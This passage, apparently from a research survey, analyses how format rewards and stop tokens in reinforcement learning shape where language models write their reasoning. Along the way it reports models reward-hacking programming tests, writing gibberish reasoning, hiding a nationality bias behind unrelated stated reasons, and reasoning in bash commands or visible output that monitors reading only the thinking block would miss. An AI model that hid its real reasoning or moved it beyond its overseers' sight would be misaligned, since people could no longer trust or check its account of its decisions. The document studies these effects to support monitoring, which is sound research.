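The loan-officer model discussed earlier learned from a reward of this kind. In the original study, *Do models say what they learn?*, Qwen-2.5-7B could earn up to 0.5 points for putting its analysis and recommendation in the right tags, up to 0.5 for answering "approve" or "reject", and up to 2 for the correct recommendation. The format bonus can be much smaller. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format a weight of 0.1.

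A developer can also multiply the two terms, so that a correct answer in the wrong format earns nothing:

R = a × f

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to make a small model solve mathematics problems with reasoning that doesn't look like mathematics. Four of its five runs use the format check as a multiplier. One of the four uses exactly the formula above, but its required format is a boxed answer with no reasoning, so it rewards the model for leaving the reasoning out. A format reward reinforces whatever pattern it checks for, whether or not that pattern involves the thinking block.

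Some projects add and multiply at once. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced an Anthropic experiment in which models learn to cheat on programming tests. Their models earned 1 point for using thinking tags properly and 4 points for passing the tests, but the 4 points depended on the tags as well. With p = 1 for a program that passes, the reward is

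R = f + 4fp = f(1 + 4p)

In a stricter design, the program matches the whole response against a fixed pattern and subtracts a penalty c for any deviation:

R = a if the response matches, −c if it does not

*Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about videos, requires an opening tag that names the reasoning mode, a think block, an answer block and a closing mode tag, with no text outside them. An output that doesn't match this format loses 2 points. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets a much larger penalty for a model that judges other models' answers in two written stages. A malformed judgement scores −100, a well-formed but wrong verdict −10, and a well-formed correct one 0.

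In the last design, the reward depends only on the final answer. But the software that runs the task needs the correct format to continue, so a malformed response usually can't lead to an answer. InftyThink+, described below, works this way.

### One group of five responses

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 five times. Three responses are correct, one with its reasoning in the thinking block and two with it in the visible output. The other two are wrong, one with its reasoning in the block and one with it in the visible output. The format check passes only the two responses that reason in the block. The table gives the GRPO advantages, using the sample standard deviation.

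| Reward | Correct, in block | Correct, visible (each of two) | Wrong, in block | Wrong, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +0.73 | +0.73 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Outcome plus equal format reward | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Outcome times format | +1.79 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

With the outcome reward alone, all three correct responses have the same advantage. The advantages of the two block responses add up to −0.37, so training on this group would push the model slightly away from the block, but only because the visible responses happened to be right more often in this sample.

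With the added reward, a correct answer outside the block and a wrong answer inside it both earn 1 point. This is the group's average, so the model learns nothing from either. The other two outcomes both push the model towards using the block, because a correct answer inside it earns 2 points and a wrong answer outside it earns 0.

Multiplying the outcome and format rewards gives the two correct visible responses the same negative advantage as the wrong ones. This pushes the model towards reasoning in the block about as strongly as adding the rewards does. The advantages of the block responses sum to +1.34, compared with +1.41 under the added reward. But the model learns less about answering correctly, because the advantages of the three correct responses sum to 0.89, compared with 1.41 under the added reward and 2.19 under the outcome reward.

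Real settings vary more than these textbook cases. The next table applies four real settings to the same five responses, assuming that the loan officer's answers are all valid recommendations and that each format check detects where the reasoning is.

| Reward | Correct, in block | Correct, visible (each of two) | Wrong, in block | Wrong, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.9, format 0.1 | +0.86 | +0.66 | −0.99 | −1.19 |
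| Loan officer: format 0.5, valid answer 0.5, correctness 2 | +1.01 | +0.55 | −0.83 | −1.29 |
| Programming tests: f(1 + 4p) | +1.75 | −0.55 | −0.09 | −0.55 |
| Two-stage judge: −100 for bad format, −10 for a wrong verdict | +1.19 | −0.73 | +1.00 | −0.73 |

The first two settings still reinforce correct answers outside the block, but less strongly, while the other two suppress them. With the penalty of 100, a wrong answer in the right format has almost the same advantage as a correct one, and the advantages of the three correct responses add up to less than zero. Jiao and colleagues intend this because they want the model to learn the format first. Once every response is in the right format, the rewards differ only by the 10 points for the verdict.

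The designs also differ when all five answers to a question are wrong. A multiplied reward is then 0 for every response and the model learns nothing, while an added reward still favours reasoning in the block. This probably mattered in the programming experiment, because Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves only about 5% of them. Early in training, most groups would have contained no passing program, but the separate point for the tags could still teach the format. A multiplied reward is also 0 for every response when none of them reasons in the block, so correct answers earn no more than wrong ones. Multiplication therefore suits a model that already uses the format fairly often.

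A small format reward can be enough to keep reasoning in the thinking block, but it has to exceed any accuracy advantage of reasoning in the visible output. In the earlier example with only two options, reasoning in the visible output scored 0.05 higher, and at β = 0.01 the best policy used the block about 6% of the time. Adding a format reward of 0.1 for using the block puts it 0.05 ahead, and the optimal odds of using it become 9 × exp(5), or about 1,300 to 1. If reasoning in the visible output were 20 percentage points more accurate, the same reward would only slow the move out of the block.

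### When every response complies

A format reward stops teaching once the model always passes the check. If f = 1 for every response, the bonus λ raises each reward and the group's average by the same amount:

(aᵢ + λ) − mean(a + λ) = aᵢ − mean(a)

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so at this stage the advantages are exactly those of the outcome reward, whatever the value of λ. Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them gives the same advantages, since a × 1 = a.

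The format reward still strongly corrects a rare lapse, as long as the check detects it and the developer keeps the reward in place. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct, but one of them puts reasoning outside the thinking block. A format reward of any positive size then gives that response an advantage of −3.75 and each of the other 15 an advantage of +0.25.

Some developers phase it out. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, trained models to answer questions by planning and running several searches. They multiply the format reward and the rewards for good planning by

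w = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

where t is the training step and T the total number of steps. Twenty steps before the nine-tenths mark, w is about 0.88, and twenty steps after it about 0.12. The reward for the final answer keeps its full weight throughout. Turning this schedule off lowered exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, from 32.9% to 30.6%, although the schedule changes the planning rewards too.

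In the last steps, the model trains almost entirely on the outcome reward. If it is equally accurate reasoning inside or outside the thinking block, it should keep the placement it has learned, based on the earlier analysis of equally rewarded responses. Training would start to favor reasoning outside the block again if that made the model more accurate. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of searches, so we can't tell from those results whether the reasoning moved.

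### When the task requires the format

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, trained models to reason in rounds. In each round, the model writes a thinking block and then a short summary between summary tags. The software extracts the summary and starts the next round with only the question and that summary, which keeps every round short. A run ends when the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary, produces an invalid format or reaches the limit of five rounds. The task reward is 1 if the last output contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

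The reward has no separate format term and largely doesn't need one, because the outcome reward already favours the format on any problem that needs more than one round. If the model omits a summary tag halfway through a long proof, the software can't start the next round, so the proof stays unfinished and the run scores 0.

The argument requires a model that can already produce the format when reinforcement learning starts. Yan and colleagues taught the model the format by fine-tuning it on a large set of existing reasoning texts, which they cut into segments and added summaries to. Without this fine-tuning, few runs would get past the first round, and GRPO would have few successful multi-round runs to reinforce.

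The reward also covers only the parts of the format that the task uses. In the published algorithm, the software looks for a summary, ends the run if it finds none, and grades the last output. A model could therefore leave its thinking block empty on an easy question such as 17 × 24, then write its arithmetic and answer after the block, without a summary. The run would end in the first round, and the model would apparently receive the full reward unless the grading program also checked the think tags.

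An optional efficiency reward favors early finishes by multiplying the task reward by 1 − ((n − 1)/5)², where n is the number of rounds. A correct answer therefore earns 1 after one round, 0.96 after two and 0.36 after five. As a model learns to finish more questions in one round, a malformed summary can lower its reward less often.

InftyThink+ also puts some of the working outside the thinking block by design, in summaries that carry intermediate results from one round to the next. To test the quality of these summaries, Yan and colleagues replaced them with another model's. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. The differences are small, but two other mathematics tests show the same reversal. Training on the outcome seems to have made the summaries more useful for the model's later reasoning,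 and a monitor that reads only the thinking blocks would miss these summaries.

*FrameThinker* (2025) uses a similar pipeline to train a model to study long videos by requesting frames over several turns. At first, training included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, and the model soon stopped requesting frames. It could reliably earn the format reward by answering at once without any reasoning, even with a guess, whereas attempting an action risked a format error and a reward of zero.

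An invented example shows why. Suppose an immediate answer has the right format 99% of the time and is correct 25% of the time, while a response that requests frames has the right format 60% of the time and is correct 30% of the time. If format and accuracy are worth 1 point each, the immediate answer earns 1.24 points on average and the response that requests frames earns 0.9. With accuracy alone, they earn 0.25 and 0.3. The format reward favoured immediate answers here because the shortest acceptable response was also the easiest to format. The developers dropped that reward, since an invalid action already ends the run.

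### What a format check can miss

In the five-response example, the format check detected where the reasoning was. A check that looks only for tags would pass all five responses if the three with visible reasoning each began with an empty pair of thinking tags. Every response would then get the same format reward, and the advantages would return to +0.73 and −1.10 whether the developer added the format and outcome rewards or multiplied them.

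A minimum length for the thinking block would help only a little. If the minimum were 100 characters, the working "17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408" would fail because it has only 42. "I'll split this multiplication into smaller parts, work through them one at a time and check the result" would pass, although it contains no arithmetic. A sentence of filler would still pass on harder questions, where real working runs to thousands of characters.

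Rewarding a model for using particular tokens can also lead it to produce them just to collect the reward. *ATLAS* (2026) trains a model to use "functional" tokens in its visual reasoning and rewards it for doing so. Without a penalty for overuse, the model wrote up to 18.7 of these tokens per response, and its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, fell from 51.3% to 47.0%. A reward for including a thinking block could similarly lead a model to write a perfunctory one, although the tokens in *ATLAS* were not thinking tags.

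A ban on text outside the required tags, as in *Video-FLAIR*, still lets a model write its reasoning in the answer block. Another part of the same reward creates an incentive to do so by penalizing long think blocks. In the shortest mode, a well-formed response earns 0.5 points, minus a penalty if its think block exceeds 120 words. A 240-word think block would lose all 0.5 points, but moving half of those words into the answer block would avoid the penalty. This would increase the total reward only if the longer answer still counted as correct.

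Developers can prevent this by restricting the answer. *Video-ToC* (2026), another project on video questions, tells its model to put a single option letter between the answer tags, which leaves no room for reasoning there. This works for multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers. But a user who asks how a contract works or why a program fails needs several paragraphs in the visible output, and a pattern can't easily distinguish an explanation from reasoning that should have been in the block.

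Reasoning can also appear in both the thinking block and the answer. A model that works out 17 × 24 in the block and then repeats the calculation in its answer passes every check that doesn't restrict the answer. This doesn't harm monitoring if the two texts agree, but they may not, as with the two reasoning texts that GPT-OSS models wrote in UK AISI's cheating experiment. The reward for thinking tags in that experiment may have taught the models to reason in a second place while still using their analysis channel.

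Even reasoning in the right place may not give the real reason for an answer. The loan-officer model learned to approve only Canadians, but it mentioned nationality in just 43.9% of its responses, about as often as before training, and never gave nationality as a reason. For a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model dismissed the deficit in its analysis if he was Canadian and treated it as a serious risk if he was American.

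The model mostly followed the analysis it wrote in the tags, though. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose analysis did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt and kept the analysis fixed. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The format reward helped to keep the analysis in its tags, but the analysis would still have given a reader the wrong explanation for the decision. The reward did not depend on whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

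### Rewards for the content of the block

A developer could respond by scoring the content of the thinking block. This is a different kind of reward because it trains the reasoning text itself. Examples include rewards for reasoning that affects the answer, like those that Yu and colleagues tried, and penalties from a judge that compares the reasoning with the result.

The legibility experiment shows how such a reward can go wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how illegible the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 1. In two of the runs, the reward was

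R = f × (0.5 + i(1 + a))

where i is the illegibility rating. If the reasoning is perfectly legible, i = 0 and the response earns 0.5 whether or not the answer is correct. At i = 0.6, a wrong answer earns 1.1 and a correct one 1.7. The format factor f makes all of this conditional on the think tags and the box.

With a simple rating prompt, the model learned to start its thinking block with a long stretch of gibberish and then solve the problem in ordinary mathematical language in the same block. This output had the correct format and received a high rating. With a stricter rating prompt, the model wrote nearly the same meaningless text for every problem, and its accuracy stayed well below that of runs with legible reasoning, even after about 4,000 steps.

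The experiment rewarded text that people can't read, which is the opposite of what a developer would normally want. The small model's failure to find reasoning that was both illegible and useful is mildly reassuring, though a larger model might manage it. Unlike a reward for tags alone, a reward for reasoning that looks careful or harmless could encourage the same padding, with the model adding acceptable text to the block without changing the working that leads to the answer. If the judge reads only the block, the reward could also encourage the model to move objectionable working into the visible output.

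### Runs with and without a format reward

No published experiment seems to compare two training runs that differ only in the format reward and count how often the reasoning appears in the thinking block, in the visible output or nowhere. That would be the most direct evidence. Several papers remove the format reward from a larger training recipe, but nearly all of them report only accuracy.

*Video-ToC* comes closest because it also reports how often the model followed the format. The other comparisons in the table come from *ATLAS*, *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) and *Atlas* (2026). The figures from *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* are for a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics in 11 languages. *Atlas* is unrelated to *ATLAS* and describes a system that learns to route questions to different models and tools.

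| Work | Accuracy with format reward | Accuracy without | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Video-ToC*, MMVU | 66.2% | 66.1% | 100% in both |
| *Video-ToC*, MVBench | 64.7% | 65.0% | 100% in both |
| *Video-ToC*, VideoMME | 58.6% | 58.6% | 100% in both |
| *ATLAS*, visual reasoning | 51.3% | 50.0% | Not given |
| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* | 75.9% | 71.7% | Not given |
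| *Atlas*, routing | 59.4% | 53.3% | Not given |

The *Video-ToC* result is consistent with saturation. Its developers had already fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples in the required format, so a format reward could do little to improve compliance. The outcome reward also enforced part of the format, because a correct answer outside the answer tags could score 0. The model wrote its reasoning between "locate" tags, and the format score shows that it used them but doesn't measure how much of its reasoning they contained. The result therefore supports dropping a format reward when the model already follows the format and the grader relies on the tags. It doesn't show what effect an outcome reward would have without these conditions.

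The losses in the other rows could have several causes. *ATLAS* attributes its loss to final answers that the grading program could not read. *Atlas* attributes its larger loss to broken tool calls and to reasoning and actions that were out of order. A model that moved its reasoning into the visible output might reason just as well there and lose no accuracy, so these figures could fail to detect the move.

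Jiao and colleagues report that without the format checks, their judging model omitted its written analysis and gave only a verdict. A model choosing between two candidate answers can guess correctly half the time, so skipping the analysis may not have reduced its accuracy much at first. The result may not carry over to competition mathematics, where a model that stopped writing out its working would lose most of its accuracy.

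Sanyal and colleagues' comparison of strict and composite rewards is more directly relevant to where a model writes its reasoning, but the prompt also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A cleaner test would keep the prompt fixed, start from a model that already uses its thinking block, and use a grader that accepts a correct answer wherever the reasoning appears.

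## How stop tokens affect where reasoning is written

A format reward scores a response after the model has finished it, but stop tokens take effect during generation, so they can restrict where a model writes its reasoning even if the reward stays the same.

"Stop token" can mean a token that the model learns to produce, a string at which the software halts generation, or a token that the software inserts. The closing think tag can be any of the three.

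If the tag that closes the thinking block is only a learned token, a model solving 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408", generates the tag and continues with "408" without generation stopping. Because the model generates the tag itself, training adjusts the tag's probability like that of any other token.

If the tag is also a stop string, the model writes the same text up to the tag, where the software stops it. There is no answer yet, so the software has to start a second call that continues from the text so far.

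If the software inserts the end-of-thinking tag, it may do so when the model has written only "17 × 20 = 340; 17 ×". The model may then finish the multiplication in the visible output.

According to Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, Hugging Face's generation function checks after every token whether to stop, for example because the response has reached a length limit or contains a stop string. In vLLM, a "stop_reason" field records which stop string or token ended the response.

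Stopping generation at a stop token cannot by itself change where a model writes its reasoning. Given a question q, the probability that the model writes thinking block z and then answer a is P(z | q) × P(a | q, z). This is the same whether it writes them in one call or two, provided the second call starts from the same tokens with the same settings and remaining token limit. Any effect must come from what else the software does at the stop, such as discarding later text, adding words, setting a new limit or splitting the training credit between the block and the answer.

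### Stopping after the answer

In an R1-style format, the software can halt generation at the closing answer tag. No experiment seems to have tested how this affects where the model reasons, so the following is inference. The stop prevents reasoning after the closing tag, but the model can still reason in the thinking block, between the two blocks, or inside the answer tags before it states the result. A model that would have answered 398 and then corrected itself to 408 after the closing tag is now graded on 398. Training would therefore favour checking the result earlier, but not necessarily in the thinking block.

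A response that reaches the length limit before the closing answer tag gets 0 from a grader that requires the tag. Training assigns credit to every token the model generated, but the end-of-response token is never among them, so this training can't teach the model to stop by itself after the answer.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes a similar gap for the closing think tag. In its experiments, a teacher model scored every token of smaller models' responses, which were limited to 7,168 tokens. The teacher gave favorable scores to the closing tags that the smaller models wrote, but almost no signal to stop at any point in the responses that were cut off. An outcome reward would probably be no more specific, because it gives a truncated response a low score without showing where the tag should have gone.

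### Halting at the end of the block

In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated the thinking and the answer separately. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight thinking texts, each ending at a closing tag or at 8,000 tokens. They cut these texts at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and generated four answers of at most 128 tokens each from every cut.

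The model can still reason in the answer, but only for 128 tokens, which is enough for 17 × 24 but far too few for most competition problems. A model that closed its thinking block immediately on a hard problem would usually fail, so the outcome reward should favour reasoning in the block. This is also an inference, because Qi and colleagues measured accuracy and thinking length but not what the answers contained.

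If the model runs out of tokens in this design, the software adds an ellipsis, the closing tag and the words "Final Answer", and the model answers from the reasoning it has, so the response doesn't automatically fail. Training ignores the inserted tokens. It compares each answer with other answers generated from the same thinking text, and gives each thinking token credit for the answers at all later cuts. If the average scores at the four cuts were 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, equally weighted, the first 2,000 tokens would get a credit of 0.625 and the last 2,000 only 0.25, before subtracting a baseline.

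The limit on visible reasoning can fail if generation doesn't stop at the closing tag. The blog post *Enforcing a Thinking Budget During GRPO in verl* (2025) describes a two-call method for verl, an open-source training library. The first call generates up to n tokens and does not stop at the closing tag. If the tag is missing, the software appends it and allows m more tokens for the answer. With n = 6,000 and m = 1,000, a model that closed its block immediately could write almost 6,000 tokens of visible reasoning in the first call. The post doesn't report that this happened, but stopping at the tag would prevent it.

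### Stopping at a tool call

Tool calls also halt generation, and they give the model another place to reason because they can contain free text, such as a comment in a program. Ronacher reports seeing older models with thinking disabled reason in bash commands that sent the text to /dev/null, which discards it. This anecdote doesn't show that training caused the behaviour, but a monitor that read only the thinking block and the final answer would have missed that reasoning.

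If a length limit cuts off a tool call, the software cannot run it and the task will usually fail, much as in the pipelines that enforce a format through the task. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* explains that training counts only the tokens the model generates, not the tool's results. Reasoning inside a tool call therefore receives credit just as reasoning in the thinking block does, though no experiment seems to have tested whether this leads models to move their reasoning into tool calls.

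### Closing the block at a token limit

In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained DeepScaleR with GRPO under limits of about 1,000 tokens each for thinking and for the solution. If the model had not closed its thinking block by the first limit, the software appended the closing tag. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 under these limits rose from about 7% to 20%.

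An unfinished block can still lead to a reward here, and a single advantage covers both the thinking and the solution. However, the model may have given the inserted tag a very low probability at that point. *Solving Without Stopping* reports one comparison in which about 79,000 other tokens ranked above the closing tag 500 tokens into a response. Training on an inserted tag as if the model had chosen it could therefore distort the update, which is a good reason to leave the tag out, as Qi and colleagues did.

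Xu and colleagues also paired the original model's thinking with the trained model's solutions, and vice versa. Training had improved both parts, but it had improved the solutions more, especially after short thinking. These results don't show whether the trained model became better at answering from incomplete reasoning or learned to finish the reasoning in its 1,000-token solution.

NVIDIA's developers did see reasoning continue after a forced closure. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the software inserts the closing tag at the first line break after the thinking budget runs out, or 500 tokens past the budget if no line break comes sooner. At first, the model compensated for short thinking with longer answers, and with small budgets it often wrote a second closing tag. Both problems disappeared after the developers added fine-tuning examples that cut the reasoning to 1,000–2,000 tokens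 but kept the original final answer.

This is good evidence that training can make an inserted tag work, though the training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The training may also make monitoring harder, because a model learns from the examples to jump from partial reasoning to a complete answer, and some of the missing steps may no longer appear anywhere.

A tighter token limit on the answer leaves less room for reasoning there. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts "Final Answer" when the thinking budget runs out and then allows only 50 more tokens. However, *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model, when prompted for a final answer, sometimes kept correcting itself instead until the software cut it off mid-sentence. The caps on non-thinking responses in hybrid training similarly restrict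 visible reasoning.

Some developers abandon unfinished responses instead of forcing an answer. *DUET* (2026) stops most responses that have no readable answer by a certain point and excludes them from training. It lets a random share of these responses continue and gives them more weight, to avoid neglecting slow, difficult questions. If 10% continued, each would count as ten responses.

Developers can also train the model to close the block at a better point. *Settle* (2026) finds positions in recorded responses where the model's answer is already correct and stays correct, and trains the model to produce the closing tag there, so no tag has to be inserted during generation. *ESTAR* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its model learns to produce a separate stop token. When it does so during training, the software appends the closing tag, checks the answer, and ends the response if the answer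 is correct.

Training can also improve an inserted token. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces the closing tag with a special token that prompts more thinking, and uses GRPO to train only that token's input embedding.

### Reasoning after an injected closing tag

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements of reasoning after an inserted tag in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. They tested four models: the 1.5B and 14B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

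Two early-exit methods, DEER and DynaSoR, use trial answers to decide when to close the thinking block. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes "Wait" and closes the block if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for one every 256 tokens and closes the block after three matching answers in a row.

The main measure was how often a model wrote a second closing tag after the inserted one. Models never wrote a second closing tag when they had closed the block themselves. Under DEER, the distilled 14B model wrote one in 16% of responses on average, and this became more common as the early exit removed more of the reasoning.

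The text between the tags looked like thinking. In that model's AIME responses with a second tag, the text between the tags had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait", compared with medians of 463 tokens and no uses after the second tag. The stray closing tags that Zhu and colleagues found after scaling Qwen3-8B's weight changes followed much the same pattern.

This continuation used up most of the tokens the early exit had saved. Across all five benchmarks, DEER shortened the 14B model's thinking by an average of 894 tokens but lengthened its answers by 705. The comparison slightly favours full reasoning, because the early-exit runs allowed longer answers.

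Counting second tags also misses reasoning in answers that don't contain one. Across the 2,087 questions, between 1% and 25% of answers contained the word "Wait", depending on the model and exit method. The distilled 1.5B model produced 29 such answers under DEER. None had a second tag, and 20 ran until the token limit.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models paid too little attention to the inserted tag. To test this, they added a constant α to the attention score s between each later token i and the tag at position I, in every layer and head:

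s̃(i, I) = s(i, I) + α

The model exponentiates these scores and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the shares of attention. Adding α = 4 to the tag's score multiplies its weight by about 55 before rescaling, so a tag that had 1% of a head's attention would then have about 36%. The researchers used α = 4 for the distilled 14B model and α = 2 for the others. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, without and with the added attention.

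| Model and exit method | Second closing tag | Tokens after the inserted tag | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, DEER | 2.2% → 0.1% | 1,059 → 557 | 42.5% → 48.0% |
| Distilled 1.5B, DynaSoR | 2.5% → 0.0% | 1,127 → 386 | 43.2% → 49.1% |
| Distilled 14B, DEER | 16.3% → 3.8% | 1,252 → 667 | 73.3% → 75.1% |
| Distilled 14B, DynaSoR | 28.4% → 13.0% | 1,761 → 1,065 | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 1.4% → 0.2% | 917 → 832 | 82.9% → 82.6% |
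| Qwen3-14B, DynaSoR | 2.9% → 1.5% | 1,786 → 1,297 | 73.3% → 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 33.9% → 28.0% | 2,282 → 2,213 | 83.2% → 81.1% |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSoR | 22.8% → 14.8% | 2,055 → 1,615 | 84.2% → 80.3% |

Both measures fell in every row, though only slightly for QwQ under DEER. When QwQ started with an empty block, it wrote another closing tag in 60% of responses, which Koh and colleagues attribute to a pattern learned in training. For the distilled 14B model, adding attention to other nearby tokens did not have the same effect, which supports the idea that the tag itself matters.

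The transition can also be influenced by means other than attention. Adding a phrase that announces the answer just before the inserted tag cut second tags in the 14B model to 0.1% and answers to 444 tokens, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Forbidding the model to write a second tag instead lengthened answers to 2,189 tokens and lowered accuracy to 69.4%. Those responses would have passed a format check that only counted tags.

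Some of the continued reasoning was useful. Under DEER, 99 of the 14B model's MATH-500 responses had a second tag, and the added attention lowered their accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy on the other responses rose slightly. The grouping may exaggerate this difference, because responses that reasoned until the limit without writing a second tag were counted among the others.

The study changed the models' inputs and attention during inference but did not update their weights. Its results show that a model can keep reasoning after an inserted tag, but not whether reinforcement learning would strengthen or remove that behaviour. If training allowed long answers after an inserted tag, an outcome reward would probably reinforce the continued reasoning wherever it improved accuracy.

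### Supplying a finished block

In an earlier study, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) closed the thinking block before the model had done any reasoning. They gave the 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a ready-made block saying that it had finished thinking. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model was about as accurate as with normal thinking and used less than a third as many tokens. On the other five benchmarks, which covered mathematics and programming, it was usually less accurate on a single attempt but caught up when it had many attempts.

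Ma and colleagues also compared the two modes at equal token budgets. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% with the ready-made block and 28.9% with normal thinking. But normal thinking rarely finishes in 700 tokens, so the software often closed the block early and forced an immediate answer. With the ready-made block, the model could use those tokens to write a step-by-step solution in the visible output. The result is therefore better evidence that a short, direct solution beats interrupted thinking than that a model can do without written reasoning.

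On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ready-made block hardly reduced the number of tokens. The model may have moved its usual thinking into the visible output, though the token count alone can't show this.

Later work shows that models differ in how they respond to a closed thinking block. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a study in which models sometimes answered directly, sometimes resumed thinking and wrote another closing tag before answering, and sometimes resumed thinking and answered without another tag.

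Hybrid models have the advantage of being trained with empty thinking blocks. In *Mid-Think* (2026), Qwen3-14B averaged 899 tokens per response on MATH-500 with thinking off and 4,904 with it on. The word "wait" appeared 329 times across the non-thinking responses and 59,288 times across the thinking ones, or about 33 times as often per token with thinking on. Accuracy was 86.3% with thinking off and 94.4% with it on.

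On Koh and colleagues' five benchmarks, the same model never wrote a second closing tag after an empty block, but its answers then averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after full thinking. Training on empty blocks therefore seems to suppress the exploratory style more than the written working. Further reinforcement learning can bring that style back, as it did in the closed-block experiments.

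### A test of the stop string alone

No two published training runs seem to differ only in the stop string. An experiment by Qi and colleagues comes closest. They left the training of the thinking unchanged but trained the answers separately, at four thinking budgets, and accuracy improved. The experiment changed the number of answers, the thinking before them and how credit was divided together, so it can't isolate the effect of the stop string.

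A cleaner test would start from a model that already reasons in its thinking block and keep the prompt, questions, reward and token limits fixed. One run would generate each response in a single call. A second would stop at the closing think tag and resume from exactly the same tokens. The two runs should differ only by chance, so a larger difference would suggest a software fault, such as a template that changes the text between calls. Further runs could each add one feature: a stop at the closing answer tag, a 128-token limit on the answer, or a closing tag inserted at a fixed length.

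During training, the researchers would measure how much reasoning each model writes in the thinking block, the visible output and any tool calls. They would also need to test every trained model in a single call with no added stops, insertions or answer limit. If a model trained with short answers still kept its reasoning in the block, it would have learned to write it there, whereas reasoning that spread into the visible output would show that only the answer limit had kept it out during training.
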